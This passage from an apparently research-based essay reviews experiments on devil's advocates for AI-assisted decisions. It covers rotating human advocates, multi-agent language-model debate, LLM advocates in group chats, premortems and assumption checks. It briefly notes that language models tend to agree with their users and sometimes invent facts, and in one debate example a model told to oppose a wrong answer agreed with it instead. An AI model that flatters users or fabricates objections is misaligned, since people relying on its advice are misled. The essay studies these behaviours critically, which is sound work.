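In making an exception, Schwartz concedes that some people are bad at the job. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that assigned advocates can struggle to argue points they don't believe, and that their objections are then superficial or less persuasive. A strict rota will regularly give the role to such people. According to INTHEBLACK, the skills an advocate needs include listening, empathy, good timing and the ability to see a situation from someone else's position. An organisation can choose a permanent advocate for these skills and let that person improve with practice.

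A permanent advocate can also learn where a particular AI system tends to fail. Suppose a committee makes 40 decisions a year with the system's help, and four of the recommendations are wrong. A permanent advocate prepares a challenge to all four and may notice what they have in common. If four members share the role equally, each prepares a challenge to only one wrong recommendation on average. The others hear the discussion but probably haven't studied the case as closely. A shared log of the system's errors would preserve some of this knowledge if each new advocate reads it.

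Rotation could also make responsibility more diffuse. If an advocate raises a concern in March and hands over the role in April, nobody may check in June whether the concern was justified. Members may also put little effort into a job they will soon give up. However, a rota names one person for each decision, so the organisation can still tell people how well their challenges turned out. In Cymek's control-room experiment, expecting individual feedback was enough to keep people checking.

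### An experiment with fixed and rotating roles

In *The Applicability Of Role Behavior Training To A Group Decision Support Environment*, Vician and DeSanctis (1996) randomly assigned groups to fixed or rotating roles, although none of the roles was a challenger. The 217 students worked in 70 groups and used meeting software to share and evaluate ideas. In the fixed-role groups, one member was the chairperson, another the recorder and a third the "technologist" for the whole session. In the rotating groups, members swapped roles after each of the first two tasks, so that each held every role once, and then received a role at random for the fourth task. A control group had no assigned roles.

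For the first three tasks, every group proposed ideas on questions such as how to increase tourism in the region. For the fourth, half the groups proposed ideas for improving campus security and the rest ranked a list of possible solutions. Vician and DeSanctis judged the fourth-task results against those of a panel of campus security experts.

The arrangement of roles did not significantly affect quality on either version of the fourth task, or the number of ideas. Their later journal article, *The Impact of Role Training in a User-driven Group Support System Environment* (2000), also reports that training people in roles did not improve the quality or quantity of decisions.

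Rotating roles did affect how much time groups spent working out how to use the software. Among groups that ended with the ranking task, those with fixed roles spent significantly less time on this over the whole session than those with rotating roles, but the difference was not significant on the ranking task alone. This mildly supports the argument that rotation wastes skill, since each new technologist had to learn the job.

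The experiment is weak evidence that rotation makes no difference to decisions. For each version of the final task, it compared only 12 groups with fixed roles to 12 with rotating ones. By a standard calculation, a comparison that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The experiment also could not show whether people tire of a permanent critic, because a recorder doesn't have to contradict colleagues.

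### Reassigning roles among language models

Researchers also have language models debate a question, often with one arguing for an answer, one arguing against it and one judging. Reassigning these roles is much easier than reorganising a committee, but Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, notes that researchers often keep the rules of debate fixed while changing other things, such as the models.

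Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which model takes which role in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*. Before each debate, three models each drafted a contribution for every role and scored all the drafts. The model whose draft for a role had the highest average score took that role for that question. On 448 graduate-level science questions, debates with roles assigned this way reached the correct answer 59.2% of the time. Three random allocations, each kept for the whole set of questions, scored between 50.7% and 55.6%.

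In this experiment, the role moved between models from question to question, based on suitability instead of a rota. The result is therefore better evidence for choosing an advocate for each decision than for taking turns. In one example, a model asked to argue against a wrong answer agreed with it instead. Its draft's low score kept it out of the role, a safeguard that a rota lacks. But the selection step also favoured drafts with correct reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from picking out good answers before the debate began.

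The order in which models speak also matters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that having the role that held the correct answer speak last could improve performance by up to 22% on reasoning tasks. If something similar happens in committees, a test of rotation has to keep the advocate's place in the speaking order constant. Otherwise, researchers might mistake the effect of speaking last for the effect of changing the speaker.

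Zargari Marandi tested a more flexible arrangement, in which a judge model reordered three other models between rounds and silenced the one it ranked lowest. The models' economic forecasts converged more than under the other rules, but agreement is not usually what a group wants from a challenger, and the study did not measure whether the forecasts became more accurate.

Counsel's *What if your devil's advocate is making things worse?* comes closest to addressing the worry about permanent critics. The company, which develops tools for deliberation among several models, claims that adding a permanent contrarian lowered quality. It instead introduced an opposing role only when the models began to agree too quickly. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the remedy changes the timing of objections rather than who raises them.

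### Repeated use and auditor rotation

The 1989 study of middle managers by Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner suggests that devil's advocacy improves with practice when the same group uses it several times. This favours a permanent advocate if the advocate's own skill matters most, but the role could rotate if the group mainly needs to learn how to respond to objections. The study compared devil's advocacy with other techniques, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

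The option-swapping in Greitemeyer and colleagues' experiment was a kind of rotation, and it did not improve decisions. But the comparison groups talked freely, without roles, so we can't separate the effect of swapping roles from the effect of having them.

Auditing already uses rotation. EU rules generally require listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, although member states can allow longer. US rules require the lead audit partner to rotate off after five. The trade-off seems similar to that of rotating challengers, because a new auditor brings a fresh eye but has to learn the business.

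Auditor rotation is meant to solve nearly the opposite problem, though. Regulators worry that an auditor who stays too long will grow too close to the client and stop objecting, whereas people who recommend rotating the devil's advocate worry that the advocate will keep objecting and be ignored. Auditors also serve for years and can refuse to approve the accounts, but a devil's advocate may serve for one meeting and has no veto. Even proof that rotation improves audits would therefore be weak evidence about whether changing the advocate at every meeting helps.

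The length of auditors' terms suggests a sensible compromise. Two or three capable, willing members could take turns as devil's advocate for several months each, with a written handover. This would keep more skill than a strict rota without leaving the job to one person indefinitely. It is a reasonable guess, but it has not been established.

### What a proper test would need

An experiment with a single decision cannot compare a permanent advocate with a rotating one, because the two arrangements are identical until someone else takes over the role. The supposed effects also take time to appear, as colleagues tire of a critic and the critic improves or falls into a routine.

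A better test would follow the same groups through a series of decisions. The design below is an illustration, not a study anyone has run. Each group has four members and meets once a week for four weeks. At each meeting it makes ten yes/no decisions, each with a recommendation from an AI system. The researchers plant two wrong recommendations per meeting, so every group faces eight wrong and 32 right ones in total. They randomly assign groups to three arms:

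- no advocate
- one member, chosen at random, who serves as advocate at all four meetings
- a different member as advocate at each meeting, in random order

The researchers should choose the permanent advocate at random, because picking the most capable person would mix the effect of keeping one advocate with the effect of choosing a good one. Since real organisations can choose their advocate, a fourth group could have a permanent advocate selected for skill. All groups should receive the same feedback after each meeting, so that advocates can learn from the system's errors.

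### How many groups it would take

Suppose groups with a permanent advocate accept 60% of the wrong recommendations, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 50% with a rotating one. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If every decision were independent, the number needed in each arm would be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

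The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much yes/no outcomes vary by chance at the two acceptance rates. The last term is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

Decisions by the same group are not independent, because some groups are more trusting than others. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is 0 if a group's decisions resemble one another no more than they resemble those of other groups, and 1 if each group accepts either all the wrong recommendations or none. With eight planted errors per group and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the researchers need to multiply the number of decisions by

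1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7

That gives about 653 decisions per arm. Dividing by eight gives 82 groups per arm, or 246 groups and 984 people across the three arms. Chiang and colleagues' experiment on reoffending had 92 groups in all. Other assumptions change the answer considerably.

| Assumptions | Groups per arm |
|---|---|
| As above | 82 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.2 | 116 |
| 16 planted errors per group | 60 |
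| Fall from 60% to 55% | 325 |

Doubling the number of planted errors reduces the number of groups needed by only about a quarter, because further decisions by the same group add less new information. The last row is the most discouraging because a fall of five points could be more realistic than one of ten, since changing who holds the role may well matter less than having an advocate at all.

The test also has to measure false overturns. In this design, the AI is right 80% of the time, so a ten-point fall in wrong acceptances would raise accuracy by two points, and a 2.5-point rise in false overturns would cancel that gain. If false overturns ran at about 5% and were also correlated at 0.1 within groups, 82 groups per arm would measure the difference between two arms to within about 2.4 points either way, which is barely precise enough. With a system that is right 95% of the time, a rise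 of about half a point would cancel the benefit, and detecting it would take a far larger study.

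## Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can also play devil's advocate. In most experiments so far, it joins a group's online chat, reads what people write and posts objections. Using a model avoids much of the friction that organisations try to manage by rotating the role, because a model has no career or friendships at risk and can be used in every meeting. It is less clear whether using one improves decisions.

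### Why software might suit the role, and why it might not

People who openly disagree with their group may fear losing its acceptance. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, propose that a language model could raise objections instead. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* points out that language models tend to agree with their users, so a designer still has to instruct the model to object.

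Chiang and colleagues also hoped that a model would offer "genuine" opposing views, unlike people who argue for things they don't believe. That seems doubtful, because objections made on instruction are no more sincere from a model than from a person. Participants in their experiment also knew that the model was a devil's advocate, since it appeared in the chat as a red skull, and Nemeth's results suggest that people would discount its arguments.

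Language models sometimes invent facts, and an objection based on an invented fact could lead a group to abandon a right answer. If the recommendation also comes from a language model, the advocate may be prone to the same errors and miss the real mistake while criticising everything else. An advocate that attacks every recommendation from a good system will mostly be wrong, and people may learn to skip its objections.

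### A direct test in groups

Chiang and colleagues tested language models as devil's advocates with 350 online participants in 120 groups. As in their 2023 experiment, participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person read a profile and made a prediction, then saw the prediction from an AI model called RiskComp. The group discussed the case in a chatroom, everyone voted again, and the majority decided. Each group judged eight defendants.

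The researchers deliberately biased RiskComp by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences from its training data. As a result, it was right about only 48% of such defendants, compared with 66% of defendants overall. In the cases used for the group task, it was right about 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. Participants had practised on eight cases with known outcomes, but none involved a defendant from the removed group, so they had no chance to discover the weakness.

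The advocates ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Some attacked RiskComp's prediction and others attacked the view that most of the group had started with. The static version posted three critiques of fewer than 20 words each at the start and then fell silent. The interactive version could reply throughout the discussion, and took up to three steps after each message:

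1. It classified the intent of the message as analysis of the case, a question to another member, or neither. It went on to the next step only if the message was analysis.
2. It classified the writer's stance. If the writer disagreed with the position under attack, it posted nothing.
3. If the writer agreed with that position, it generated one or two sentences challenging the writer's reasoning, using the whole discussion so far as context.

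The interactive advocate set against RiskComp challenged people who agreed with RiskComp's predictions but never those who rejected them, even when RiskComp was right. For example, if RiskComp predicted that a man would reoffend, the advocate would question someone who wrote that his long record made this likely, but would not reply to someone who wrote that he had probably settled down with age.

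Only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than the 24 groups with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.002 to 0.269 (p = 0.047). To account for some cases being harder, Chiang and colleagues compared each group with others that had judged the same defendant. On a yes/no decision, the gain is at most about seven percentage points, or about one more correct decision for every two groups.

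This evidence is fragile. The researchers compared four advocates with the control groups, and a common correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. The gain also came mainly from the familiar kinds of case, where it was not quite significant on its own (p = 0.069). The groups did not reliably improve on the unfamiliar kind, where they most needed protection.

Chiang and colleagues suggest that one reason for this is that the advocate knew nothing about RiskComp's training data. One static advocate asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. This was close to the flaw the researchers had built in, but the group had no evidence to answer the question. An organisation that knows its system's weaknesses could tell the advocate about them, so that the advocate could raise them in the relevant cases.

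### Did groups follow fewer wrong recommendations?

None of the four advocates significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp's wrong predictions, so the experiment does not show that the more accurate groups rejected more of them. The interactive advocates seemed to do slightly better than the static ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.063).

Chiang and colleagues report that the interactive advocate improved "appropriate reliance", by which they mean overall accuracy. The results don't show whether the extra correct decisions came from accepting more right predictions, rejecting more wrong ones, or both. There was a hint that groups followed correct predictions more often when a static advocate challenged RiskComp (p = 0.062). Perhaps the objections led people to recheck the evidence, which supported the prediction.

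The experiment could easily have missed a real fall in over-reliance. Each group faced an average of only 3.5 wrong predictions, so the key comparison was between about 98 wrong predictions with the interactive advocate and 84 with no advocate. If groups normally accept about two-thirds of wrong predictions, as they did in the 2023 experiment, a comparison of this size would reliably detect only a fall of about 20 percentage points or more. For much the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring that none of the advocates significantly increased the rejection of correct predictions.

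RiskComp was also an unusually easy target for the advocates. It was right in only about 56% of the cases, so an objection to its prediction was nearly as likely to be right as wrong. At that accuracy, an advocate that corrected 30% of wrong recommendations could also overturn up to 23% of right ones without doing net harm. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an experiment on individual users, included an AI assistant that was right 71% of the time. The limit for that assistant would be 12%, still well above the limit of about 3% in the earlier example of a system that is right 90% of the time.

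Advocates that attacked the majority's view had no significant effect on accuracy. This mildly conflicts with the earlier advice to aim an advocate at the group's view instead of the AI's recommendation. But only 40 groups had such an advocate, and the difference between the two targets was not significant (p = 0.064). Attacking the AI's recommendations would also do more harm if the AI were better. Still, the interactive advocate prompted longer discussions when it attacked RiskComp than when it attacked the majority. Chiang and colleagues suggest that criticising the majority may have shaken people's confidence and made them less willing to talk.

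### The most accurate groups were the least satisfied

Participants who faced the interactive advocate against RiskComp made the most accurate decisions but rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for the static advocate against RiskComp. The interactive group also found their teammates' information less useful than participants without an advocate did (3.82 versus 4.41). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort. If so, a satisfaction survey could lead an organisation to drop an advocate that was helping.

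The chat logs show why people found the software both useful and annoying. It sometimes invited quiet members to speak or corrected a misreading, as when one group seemed to think that a 21-year-old defendant was a juvenile. But it also repeated arguments until people ignored it, and pressed groups to consider facts that were not in the profile. Its three steps took time, so some replies arrived after the conversation had moved on.

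The participants could be careless with facts too. In one group, the advocate pointed out that the current charge was only a misdemeanour. A participant replied that the defendant was "probably member of a gang", though nothing in the profile supported this.

Current models would probably repeat themselves less and follow a conversation better. But that does not show that people would take their objections more seriously, or that the objections would be most persuasive when the recommendation was wrong.

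### Speaking up for a junior colleague

Two experiments in South Korea involved groups in which one person had less power than the rest. In the first, reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 48 people in 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" made business decisions, such as which employee to promote to team leader. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe choice and the junior's a bold one. The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus, so the junior had a reason not to annoy them.

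Each group made one decision without AI and another with a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. The system compared each new objection with earlier ones to limit repetition. With the system, average satisfaction with the decision process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 out of 7, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological safety (here, how safe people felt about disagreeing) and workload did not change significantly. The experiment did not measure whether decisions were correct or how much groups relied on AI, since the tasks had no right answer and the system made no recommendation.

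The team also designed a system to hide who was dissenting (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Amplifying Minority Voices*). A junior member could privately send it an opinion, which it would reword and post as its own. The designers expected this to make disagreement safer.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested the idea with 96 people in 24 groups. Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. For the decision with AI, 12 groups used the counterargument system and 12 used a version that mixed counterarguments with the junior's reworded messages. The seniors did not know about the private channel. The juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

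| | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and reworded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The juniors' average safety rating with counterarguments and its standard deviation are identical in the 2025 and 2026 papers, so the later study apparently includes the earlier groups. Its counterargument results are therefore probably not a second, independent success.

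The private channel backfired. Juniors saw the group ignore their opinions when the AI posted them, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors also had to write to the AI while following the discussion, then wait for its next turn to post. The system made a sincere objection look like a routine one from a machine, which is the opposite of what Nemeth's results support.

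Only 12 juniors used the private channel, so these averages are imprecise. The simpler counterarguments seemed to make some juniors feel less alone in disagreeing. One said that the AI's objections meant they weren't the only one who stood out. This fits the experiment on escalating commitment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, in which an assigned advocate helped groups that already contained a real dissenter. But across all conditions, groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time. Like the first experiment, this one did not measure whether decisions were correct.

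### Software objections compared with written prompts

An organisation might get a similar benefit from a good list of questions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* tested this with 45 design students, who each drafted improvements to a local government website for reporting problems such as potholes. Fifteen then reviewed their own work. Another 15 followed written prompts about how different people's interests might conflict. The last 15 received eight objections, in two rounds, from an AI agent based on GPT-4.1. Each objection represented a group such as older residents or city staff.

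Students who reviewed their own work then edited an average of 0.53 ideas, compared with 1.60 for those with written prompts and 1.93 for those with the agent. Both forms of help led to significantly more editing than self-review, but the difference between them was not significant. Since the written prompts followed the same steps as the agent's instructions, the questions themselves may explain much of the increase in editing.

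The agent seemed better at getting students to rethink an idea instead of adding detail. Five students who used the agent rewrote ideas, compared with one who used the written prompts and none who reviewed their own work. For example, after the agent objected that older people might not use smartphones or computers, a student changed a chatbot that would answer every question into one that passed people on to the city's call centre. The written prompts seemed to discourage new ideas. Students who used them added an average of 0.80 new ideas, compared with 2.13 after self-review and 1.27 with the agent.

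The study counted changes and asked students to rate their own work, but it reported no independent rating of the designs and did not measure correct decisions or reliance on an AI recommendation. An edit may fix a weakness or spoil a good idea, so an agent can score well on the number of edits by raising objections that are persuasive but wrong. Students were fairly selective, though. About half of the labels they gave the objections were "useful" and about a quarter were "not useful". The paper also warns that designers may treat ideas that survive the agent's criticism as properly tested, even though no real resident has seen them.

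### Helping a group choose an applicant

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment that did measure correct decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three did a hidden profile task in which they had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone saw four of them, and each member privately saw another two. Each member's own information pointed to a different candidate.

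In two-thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 monitored the chat. Whenever someone posted a message, it scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for helpfulness: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to contribute, or playing devil's advocate by suggesting an alternative. If the highest score was above 70, the system wrote and posted that response. The devil's advocate score went up when members agreed quickly without exploring other options, so the system did not object to everything they said. It never saw the candidates' ratings, so it had no basis for favouring any candidate.

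| | Groups in which all three chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| No AI | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| AI messages sent privately to each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| AI messages sent to the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

Groups with either form of help were significantly more likely to decide correctly than groups without AI (p = 0.022). Their odds of a correct decision were 2.7 times as high, but the size of the effect is still uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 6.28.

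We can't credit the devil's advocate alone, because the system also summarised discussions and encouraged quiet members. Groups that received shared messages revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 for groups without AI, and this may have helped. But private messages didn't significantly increase the number of these facts revealed, and led to the same number of correct decisions. Córdova and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues in which a language model increased information sharing without reliably improving accuracy.

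The scoring rule may explain part of the gain. A decision counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. In some of the extra successes, two members may have been likely to choose correctly without the AI, and its messages helped persuade the third. A hiring committee that decides by majority vote might therefore gain less.

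The groups did not receive an AI recommendation, so the experiment did not directly test over-reliance. It is most relevant to cases where a recommendation is wrong because the system lacked information that group members have. Software that draws out this information could expose the mistake even if it could not judge the case itself.

No experiment described here tested whether people tire of a software advocate over months of use. The groups judging defendants made eight decisions with theirs, and the groups choosing a candidate made only one.

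### One person with more than one AI opinion

Many people decide alone, so there is no group for a devil's advocate to join. They might instead see a second AI opinion, or arguments on both sides of the recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes remedies that get people to consider the evidence themselves from those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The first kind includes "evaluative AI", which Miller proposed in 2023 to help people weigh the evidence for and against each option, instead of just giving them an answer to accept or reject.

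Adding more AI-generated text does not necessarily reduce over-reliance. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI recommendation to help predict someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some also saw a language model's analysis, presented in one of two ways. Neither presentation significantly changed their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance in either task.

Objections phrased as questions may also have drawbacks. *Engaging with AI* (2025) warns that asking users questions can lead them to overthink or to rely too little on the AI. It reports better results from showing the AI's confidence, which helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. A confidence figure is much quicker to read than a debate, but it helps only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

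Questioning a language model can help people notice its mistakes without making them better than the model overall. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who could consult a model while answering questions did worse than the model alone. They moved towards its initial answer less often when that answer was wrong, partly, the paper suggests, because some participants drew out relevant information by questioning the model. But they evidently lost more by rejecting or overlooking its correct answers than they gained by resisting its mistakes.

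The experiments by Lu and colleagues remain the most direct test of a second opinion. In them, a second opinion made people reject more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones. The practical problem is therefore to get a second opinion that disagrees mainly when the first is wrong.

### When two models make the same mistake

Suppose two models each get 10% of yes/no cases wrong. The first makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the second judges the same cases without seeing the first one's answers. The formula for two human checkers also applies here. The second model's usefulness depends on the correlation between the two models' errors.

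| Correlation between errors | Wrong recommendations the second model disputes | Right recommendations it disputes | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 45 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 18 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10% |

When the models disagree in this example, there is an even chance that the first is wrong, so a person should check these cases. A higher correlation makes disagreements rarer but no less worth checking. The danger is that a person may feel too safe when the models agree. If the models' errors are unrelated, agreement cuts the risk of a wrong answer from 10% to about 1%, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the risk is still 8.5%.

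Choosing a model from a different company may reduce the overlap in errors, but is not guaranteed to, because companies train their models on much of the same text. The overlap will also vary with the task. An organisation can measure it by running both models on past cases with known outcomes and counting how often both are wrong on the same case.

When a devil's advocate disagrees, that is not a sign that the recommendation may be wrong, because it is instructed to object every time. Its value depends on raising stronger objections to wrong recommendations than to right ones, which is unlikely if it tends to make the same mistakes as the system it challenges. The experiment on reoffending largely avoided this problem because RiskComp was a statistical model trained on court records and the advocate was a language model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens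 when one language model challenges another.

One untested way to keep the warning is to ask the second model for its own answer before showing it the recommendation, and to ask for objections only afterwards. People could then see whether the model disagreed before being told to. This would not help when both models lack the same crucial fact, which somebody would have to supply.

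## Red-teaming a decision before it is final

Telling reviewers to disagree does little to help them find a fact that the AI system never had. Project managers and intelligence agencies use more specific methods, which direct people to particular weaknesses in a decision before it is final. People often call these methods red-teaming, but the term has two meanings.

When AI companies red-team a model, testers try to make it fail, for instance by writing prompts that draw out dangerous instructions, and they list the faults they find. A decision red team instead attacks a choice that people are about to make, often on a model's advice, and the assumptions behind it. A model can do well in testing and still recommend the wrong supplier because nobody told it that the supplier had moved its factory. A decision red team can also use the testers' list of the model's faults. The software advocate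 in the reoffending experiment had no such list.

### Three questions for an AI-ranked shortlist

Suppose a hospital wants a three-year supply of surgical gloves. An AI system scores each bid out of 100 on price, delivery record and finances, and ranks Supplier A just ahead of Supplier B. The purchasing committee agrees and plans to sign on Friday.

| | Weight | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
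| Price | 50% | 90 | 80 |
| Delivery record | 30% | 90 | 95 |
| Finances | 20% | 70 | 80 |
| Total | | 86.0 | 84.5 |

A red team could start by asking what information the system lacked. The delivery scores cover the past three years, but Supplier A moved to a new factory last year. One of the hospital's buyers knows about the move, which is not in the system's data. People can easily neglect whatever a recommendation leaves out. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), an experiment on AI support for pilots, treated it as over-reliance when a pilot chose the airport that the AI recommended without considering traffic.

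The team should also ask which changes to the inputs would reverse the advice. Supplier A leads by only 1.5 points. Delivery counts for 30% of the total, so A loses its lead if its delivery score falls by more than five points, from 90 to below 85. A would also lose its lead if its price score fell by more than three points or its finance score by more than 7.5. The committee should therefore check the price and the deliveries before the accounts. If the software does not show its formula, reviewers can change one input at a time and run it again. With a language model, they may need several runs for each change because its answers vary.

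Finally, the team should ask how this case differs from the ones the developer used to test the system. If the tests covered one-off orders of office supplies, good results are weak evidence that the system gives good advice on a long contract for something surgeons cannot work without.

### The premortem

In a premortem, people assume that a decision has already failed and explain why. *The premortem*, an online chapter on the technique, sets out the steps given by the psychologist Gary Klein in 2007. Applied to the glove contract, they would run as follows:

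1. The chair briefs the committee on the plan to sign with Supplier A.
2. The chair announces that it is a year later and the contract has failed badly. The hospital has run out of gloves and postponed operations.
3. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet out of politeness.
4. Members take turns to read out one reason each, until the chair has recorded them all.
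5. The chair uses the list to strengthen the plan, or the committee reconsiders the choice.

Everyone has to find faults, so nobody has to object alone as a devil's advocate does. Writing privately also gives people a chance to raise facts that only they know. In one of Klein's examples, a member of a military software project who had previously kept silent pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

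Like a devil's advocate, a premortem can overlook what the system left out, such as a good bidder it ranked too low. The committee could run a second, shorter round, imagining that a rejected supplier is now serving a neighbouring hospital very well and asking what the ranking missed.

### Lower confidence and better decisions

Advocates of the premortem often cite a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. *The premortem* points out that people in the experiment who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein misdescribed this result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes correctly.

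Veinott and colleagues tested the full technique in 2010. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions that included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. After students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar fall with 53 students and a plan for responding to a security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly, so someone reviewing AI advice without a group may also be able to use the method.

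A premortem can lower a committee's confidence without improving its decision. Suppose committees feel 90% sure of their choices but are right only 70% of the time. If a premortem lowers their confidence to 75%, their view of their chances becomes more realistic, but they will still be right 70% of the time if they sign the same contracts. The doubt is useful only if it leads someone to check a fact, change the plan or choose another supplier. If the committees had been right 95% of the time, the same loss of confidence would have made their view less realistic.

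*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies suggesting that people may not act on the doubt a premortem raises. Across the studies, 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but participants were no more likely to act to improve their results. They also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck. A purchasing committee might likewise blame a global shortage and overlook its own failure to ring Supplier A's customers. The chair could guard against this by asking for at least one cause that the committee could check before Friday.

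The evidence that premortems improve the quality of the risks people identify is more encouraging. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, which had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Experts who judged the results blind found that premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and proposed better changes to the plan. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise. But there can have been only about 20 teams, and everyone knew that their job was to find risks.

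In a small field experiment that measured performance directly, teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six short exercises, half after a premortem and half after a standard military review. They committed fewer fouls after the premortem and took no longer. This is encouraging, but the experiment tested how well teams carried out a plan, not how well they judged whether a recommendation was right. None of these premortem experiments involved AI advice.

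### Checking key assumptions

An assumption check is narrower than a premortem. Reviewers list what must be true for the recommendation to be right, then ask how they know each item, what would follow if it were false and who could find out in time. The ranking of Supplier A depends on the assumptions that its past deliveries predict its future ones, that it can hold its price for three years and that its figures are accurate. The first is the obvious one to test because A has moved to a new factory. If A's deliveries since the move score only 82, its total falls to 83.6 and B comes first.

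*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested a version of this check on AI advice. The 214 participants reviewed an AI-generated plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans: a wrong step in one, a missing essential step in another and irrelevant steps in the third. Each error carried over into the draft.

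After a first look at the plan, 45 participants picked a step and identified an assumption behind it. Another 50 picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. Another 59 did both exercises, and 60 did neither. Everyone then gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted errors.

People who checked assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who asked "what if" accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but the difference between people who checked assumptions and those who did neither exercise was not. The claim in the paper's summary that the assumption check reduced over-reliance most effectively therefore goes further than this comparison supports. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected the two sound plans.

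A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results, most likely because someone coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round. It ranks the four groups in reverse order and has people doing better on the flawed plans, where their raw accuracy was lower. As reported, it shows that checking assumptions halved the odds of an accurate judgment compared with doing neither exercise. If the coding was reversed, it favours the assumption check over no check, though without correcting for the number of comparisons.

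Uneven dropout may also have affected the results. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started at about the same size. At least a quarter of those assigned to the assumption check must have left before the end, and the people who stayed may have been more diligent. Checking assumptions is easy to do and did not significantly increase participants' mental workload, so it is worth trying, but this experiment does not establish that it works better than an ordinary careful look. Participants' ratings were again a poor guide, since participants found the "what if" exercise more helpful.

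### Competing hypotheses

The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) came out of intelligence work and appears in official American and British guides for analysts. Analysts list every plausible explanation, instead of collecting support for the one they favour, and rate how well each piece of evidence fits each one. They set aside evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, because it cannot help them choose. They then add up only the contradictions and prefer the explanation with the fewest. Finally, they test whether the result depends on a few doubtful ratings and note what future evidence would change their minds.

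The hospital might compare three accounts of Supplier A's bid for the glove contract. The illustrative ratings below run from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly fits).

| Evidence | A will deliver reliably at this price | A's price is too low to last | A's price will last, but deliveries will get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
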